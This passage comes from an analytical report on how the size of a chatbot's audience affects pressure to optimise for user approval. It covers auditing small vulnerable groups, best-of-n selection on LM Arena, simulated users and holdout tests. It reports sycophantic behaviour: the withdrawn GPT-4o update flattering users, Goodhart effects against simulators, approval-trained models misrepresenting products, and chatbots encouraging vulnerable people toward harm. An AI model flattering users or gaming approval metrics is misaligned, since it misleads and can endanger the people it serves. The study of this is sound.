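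Evidence from real users is indirect. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude, and a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. Such risks were more common when users were vulnerable, but vulnerable people may bring riskier questions, so this doesn't show that Claude learned from feedback to treat them differently. Meta's extra hearts came mostly from emotional uses, but Han and colleagues compared kinds of conversation and didn't compare vulnerable users with others.

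Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. But a few widely reported cases aren't enough to separate the effect of that training from the effect of the kind of people those apps attract.

The experiments also leave the threshold untested, because Williams and colleagues varied the share of vulnerable users but not the total amount of feedback. With 160 conversations a round, a group making up one in 10,000 users would appear about once every 62 rounds, so the model could have learned almost nothing about it. The arithmetic implies that a larger audience makes smaller groups learnable, and this fits the findings of Souly and colleagues, but testing it would require increasing the volume of ratings while holding the group's share constant.

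### Auditing small groups

A large audience also helps a developer find harm. An audit can use every message the group sends, whether or not anyone rated the answer. Suppose 5% of the answers to the group are harmful, compared with 2% for everyone else. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 400 of the group's messages. The service with a million messages a day receives that many in four days, and the one with a billion in six minutes. Even the smaller service could therefore discover the harm years before it had enough ratings to learn the group's preferences.

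But the auditor first has to find those messages. If there are 100 of them in a million, a classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 1,000. The auditor would have to check around 4,400 flagged messages to get 400 real examples. OpenAI describes the same difficulty and compares it to testing for a rare disease. The examples also have to come from enough different people, because an auditor can learn little about the group from 400 messages sent by a handful of heavy users.

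The people or models grading the answers need information about the users who received them. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), answers to highly vulnerable users scored 5 out of 7 for safety when the graders had no information about the user, and 3 when they had it. Even experts with context can disagree. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

Checking many groups produces false alarms. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, made 518 comparisons between subgroups, and only five remained significant under its strictest correction. Without any correction, about 26 would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. Dividing the 5% threshold by 518, the simplest remedy, would raise the number of messages needed in the example from about 400 to nearly 1,200.

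Some groups will still be too small to test conclusively. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a group with only a few examples may never provide conclusive evidence, however large the disparity. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing medical risk models, flags such groups instead of testing them and doesn't treat an inconclusive result as evidence that a group is safe.

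Audits can lead to improvements when a developer knows which group to examine. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to define good responses to people in distress, then retrained its model. It estimates that responses falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%.

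Groups that nobody has thought of are harder to protect. A list of vulnerable groups drawn up in advance would not have included people who like red, for example. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tests subgroups discovered in the data as well as those defined in advance. A chatbot developer could do the same by grouping conversations in which the model behaves unusually, then checking any pattern on new conversations. The conversations would have to include real prompts from the product, which outside auditors rarely have.

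## Whether more users must mean more pressure

It seems natural to assume that a chatbot with a billion users is under more pressure to please them than one with a million. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. More users give a developer more usable feedback.
2. The developer trains on that feedback or uses it to choose between versions.
3. More feedback allows stronger selection.
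4. The developer selects as strongly as the feedback allows.
5. What users reward differs from what benefits them.

If the first four premises are true, pressure grows with the number of users. To conclude that users end up worse off, we also need the last premise. Each premise holds for some products, but none is guaranteed.

### How much feedback developers use

More users produce more reactions, but a developer may need only a fixed number of them. To detect a 10% change in a reaction that users leave on 0.1% of messages, a test needs about 1.6 million messages per arm, regardless of the product's size. Run over a week, that test would use almost half the traffic of a service with a million messages a day, but less than 0.05% of the traffic of a service with a billion a day.

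Developers leave a lot of feedback unused. OpenAI's A/B tests reach only a small number of users, and Han and colleagues trained on about 1% of the messages needed to collect their heart reactions. The main reward Meta used to train its AI characters came from paid annotators, whose number doesn't depend on the number of users.

Some of the extra feedback also repeats what the developer already has. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 197,217 prompts from LM Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, and found that about 20% in a typical month were duplicates or near-duplicates. Another vote on a familiar question reduces noise but adds no information about unfamiliar ones. Growth can bring new kinds of question too. The share of non-English prompts on the site rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025.

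The developer decides whether any of this reaches the model. Apple, for example, says it doesn't train on user interactions.

### What a larger audience makes possible

The table compares three services whose users each send one message a day and react to 0.1% of messages. In the third row, each reaction counts as one side-by-side choice.

| | 1 million users | 100 million users | 1 billion users |
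|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest relative change in reactions that one test on all traffic will reliably find in a week | 6.7% | 0.67% | 0.21% |
| Separate one-week tests, each able to find a 10% change | 2 | about 220 | about 2,200 |
| Ceiling on the gain from a year's feedback, compared with the smallest service | – | +17% | +24% |
| Wait for 180 ratings from a group that sends one in 10,000 messages | about 5 years | 18 days | less than 2 days |

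Only the number of tests a developer can run in parallel grows in proportion to its audience. The developer also needs enough variants to use that capacity, and larger companies start roughly 500 new ones a week, based on the figure from Kohavi and colleagues. The largest service would therefore run out of variants to test before it ran out of users, unless it looked for smaller effects. If it wanted to detect changes of 1%, it could run only about 22 tests at once.

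Precision improves only with the square root of the number of users. The maximum gain from training barely increases with more users, because it follows the square-root-of-log law from Aouad and colleagues.

For the rare group, audience size matters only up to a threshold. If a developer trains a new version every month or two, a service with 100 million users has already passed that threshold, and growing to a billion only lets the developer learn the group's preferences sooner.

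More feedback allows stronger selection, but how much stronger depends on what the feedback is used for. A developer whose user base grows a thousandfold gets much better at detecting small differences and learning about small groups, but only slightly better at training a model that the average user likes.

### Selection on public votes

A developer with no users of its own can still select for approval, because other organizations collect votes. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had 27 unreleased versions of its models on LM Arena in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten over three months. A company that tests many versions this way and releases the one with the highest score is doing best-of-n with someone else's visitors. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site.)

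The two sides disagree about how much testing multiple versions inflates scores. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, although another passage of the paper gives 50 points for twenty versions. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of quality in the simulation arbitrarily. LMArena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this effect disappears as new votes arrive.

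A rough calculation supports LMArena's claim about luck. With 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a score by about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high. When Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice, it scored 1,069 and 1,052, a difference within the margin of error.

But the released model's behavior depends on real differences between versions, not on luck. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of another model, both of which had done well on internal tests, and the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, and it means the higher-scoring version would win about 55% of votes between the two. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help providers find their best model. That's fair if "best" means the model the site's visitors like most. Simon Willison,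 who blogs about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first reply left out the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the winner. LMArena has since said it will mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive if a provider tested more than ten models in parallel.

Votes can also go directly into training. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from LM Arena. On a set of prompts from the site, the copies beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The training run was short and could include at most about 116,000 examples from the site, fewer than the number of side-by-side choices ChatGPT users make on an ordinary day.

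LMArena points out that the first test used 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so it doesn't prove that human voters would have preferred the new copies. The test still shows that a modest amount of data from other people's users can make a model fit a particular taste much more closely while its general knowledge stays roughly the same.

That taste may not be good. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and so has an interest in the matter, reviewed 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52% of them. That is high, since annotators usually disagree with each other on 25% to 40% of comparisons, but Surge AI was applying its own standards. It also says that Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for the site, and that this version, when asked for the time, gave bullet points, bold text and emojis but no answer.

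### Simulated users

Developers can also train assistants with simulated users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One run used an ordinary language model instructed to play a user, and another used a model fine-tuned on WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with OpenAI's models. Other language models scored each conversation to provide the reward.

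Afterward, 283 people worked on pieces of writing with two assistants at once and picked the better answer at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of the time against the untrained one, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1%.

The role-playing run is a clear case of a Goodhart effect. The assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with the simulator it had trained against, yet real people showed no preference for it. Suh and colleagues think role-playing models are too cooperative and predictable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* describes the same problem in customer service, where simulated customers quietly changed approach after an agent's mistake instead of pushing back as real ones did. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating customers, and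 Suh and colleagues also got no significant benefit from a larger role-playing model. But enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate over the untrained assistant from 68% to 75% on a benchmark of real conversations.

Real behavior therefore matters, but a developer can get it from a public dataset instead of collecting it. Models that role-play users may also be good enough for some tasks. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes UserRL, a system that used simulated users to train a mid-sized open model. The trained model outperformed proprietary ones, and tests with real people confirmed the result. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user also supplies the ratings, so training needs no separate judge.

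Approval from simulated users can have the same side effects as approval from real ones. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that would win over an audience of twenty simulated people. They asked human participants to choose between product descriptions written by one of the models before and after training. The participants preferred the description written after training in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The share of the model's descriptions that misrepresented the product had risen from 2.3% to 2.6%.

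That is a small increase, and the results for social media posts were mixed. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts for one model and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. But the training made both models more persuasive to people without anyone having to use them.

### What a developer can hold back

The weakest premise is that developers select as strongly as their feedback allows. A developer can select less strongly in several ways, most directly by putting less weight on user approval during training. When Han and colleagues tripled the weight on predicted hearts, the gain in hearts also roughly tripled, whereas a thousand times as much feedback would have raised the ceiling on improvement by only about a fifth. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that this weight, which a developer can easily change, matters more than the number of users.

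A divergence budget limits how far training can move the model in total, whichever rewards drive the change. Meta's cap on win rates is a cruder limit of the same kind. Both work best when the developer sets them before seeing how much going further would improve its metrics.

Other rewards can also compete with approval. A program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a mathematical answer is correct, and a second model can grade responses against written principles. According to OpenAI, its reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), and whether users like them. Only the last requires users. If flattery lowers a response's accuracy score, training can make flattery rarer even though people enjoy it. But these checks also push the model toward whatever satisfies the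 tests or the grader, and they are least useful where the right answer is hard to define, as in advice about a marriage.

The developer can also refuse to release a version that did well in tests. OpenAI promised to do this after the GPT-4o update, and it planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could try a model and comment on it before launch. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o, against the wishes of people who had become attached to it. The retirement is only weak evidence of restraint, because the company was risking little. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the model daily.

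A long-run holdout group helps a developer decide when to limit optimization. The developer leaves a random 1% of users on an older version for six months or a year while everyone else gets the updates. Comparing the two groups shows the combined effect of many changes that each passed a one-week test. If 60% of users are still active after six months, a 1% holdout group can reliably show a difference in that share as small as about 1.4 percentage points with a million users, or about 0.14 points with 100 million.

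A large audience therefore makes this check more precise as well. But if the developer measures only how many people stayed, the check will miss the same problems as the shorter tests, because users may stay with a chatbot that misleads them. To find those problems, the developer would have to ask both groups how they are doing or have experts review their conversations. It would also have to give the holdout group urgent safety fixes, which would make the comparison less clean.

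### Public promises and commercial pressure

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company didn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people had done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. The company also said it had changed how it used feedback since the GPT-4o update and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness.

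OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) stated the promise more bluntly: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The same post announced that OpenAI would test advertisements on the free and Go plans in the United States, and promised that advertising wouldn't influence answers.

The promise is narrower than it seems. OpenAI also said in August that it paid attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful. A chatbot could get better at bringing people back without keeping them longer, for example by ending a short chat with a teaser for tomorrow. If the company selects versions that raise return visits, it is optimizing for a form of engagement, even if time spent doesn't rise. Return visits are probably a better measure than time spent, but the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw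 did well on them.

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement with the target of 5% more daily users was a "Code Orange", and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Sam Altman declared a "code red" in December. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks to concentrate on ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reports that the company also delayed its advertising plans. OpenAI was then putting popularity ahead of advertising revenue, so competition for users can push a company to seek their approval even when it isn't selling their attention to advertisers.

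Advertising could add to the pressure, since more conversations mean more places to put an advertisement. EPIC (2025), a privacy campaign group, objected in October 2025 to Meta's use of chatbot conversations for advertising. Its letter cited analysts who thought Meta's chatbot could greatly increase engagement by starting conversations unprompted. A letter from campaigners is weak evidence about Meta's intentions, but Nie and colleagues report that Meta judged its AI characters by engagement.

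AiNews reports that Anthropic, unlike some other companies, has said Claude will stay free of advertising. This removes the incentive to increase use for ad revenue, but Anthropic still has a reason to keep subscribers using Claude, because people rarely keep paying for a subscription they have stopped using.

The commercial case for using feedback also gets stronger as a product grows. A change that raises daily use by 0.1% brings 1,000 extra people a day to a service with a million daily users, and a million extra to a service with a billion. Finding that change needn't cost the larger service much more in staff and training runs. A large developer can still choose not to use its feedback, but it gives up more by doing so than a small one would.

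### How growth changes what people ask for

A product can gain users without any change in how well their ratings reflect their interests, as when a coding assistant gains more programmers. But growth often brings new uses. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery is more of a risk in personal advice than in fixing a spreadsheet, and users are less likely to find out that an answer was wrong. When a product expands from technical work into personal advice, its feedback may therefore become a worse guide to what benefits users. The cause would be the new uses rather than the number of users, so a small companionship app could have the same problem from its first day.

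### Complaints grow too

A larger audience also finds faults sooner. Suppose a fault affects one message in a million, each from a different user, and one in a hundred of those users reports it. If the developer investigates after ten reports, the investigation will start after nearly three years at a million messages a day, after ten days at 100 million, and after one day at a billion.

In all three cases, though, about 1,000 people will have run into the fault before the tenth report, so the larger service's finding it sooner doesn't reduce the number affected by then. If the repair takes three days, another 3,000 people will be affected at the largest service and only three at the smallest. To reduce harm by finding faults sooner, a large developer has to release each version to a small share of users first and wait for reports before releasing it more widely.

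Some of this correction does happen. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days of users' complaints. It also tests new models on conversations that users have flagged for factual errors. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor in especially difficult flagged conversations.

However, people complain about what they dislike. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, a month before the failed update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and the company later regarded the emails as one of the first signs of trouble. These users were delighted, so a count of complaints would have missed them, and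 OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for psychological distress.
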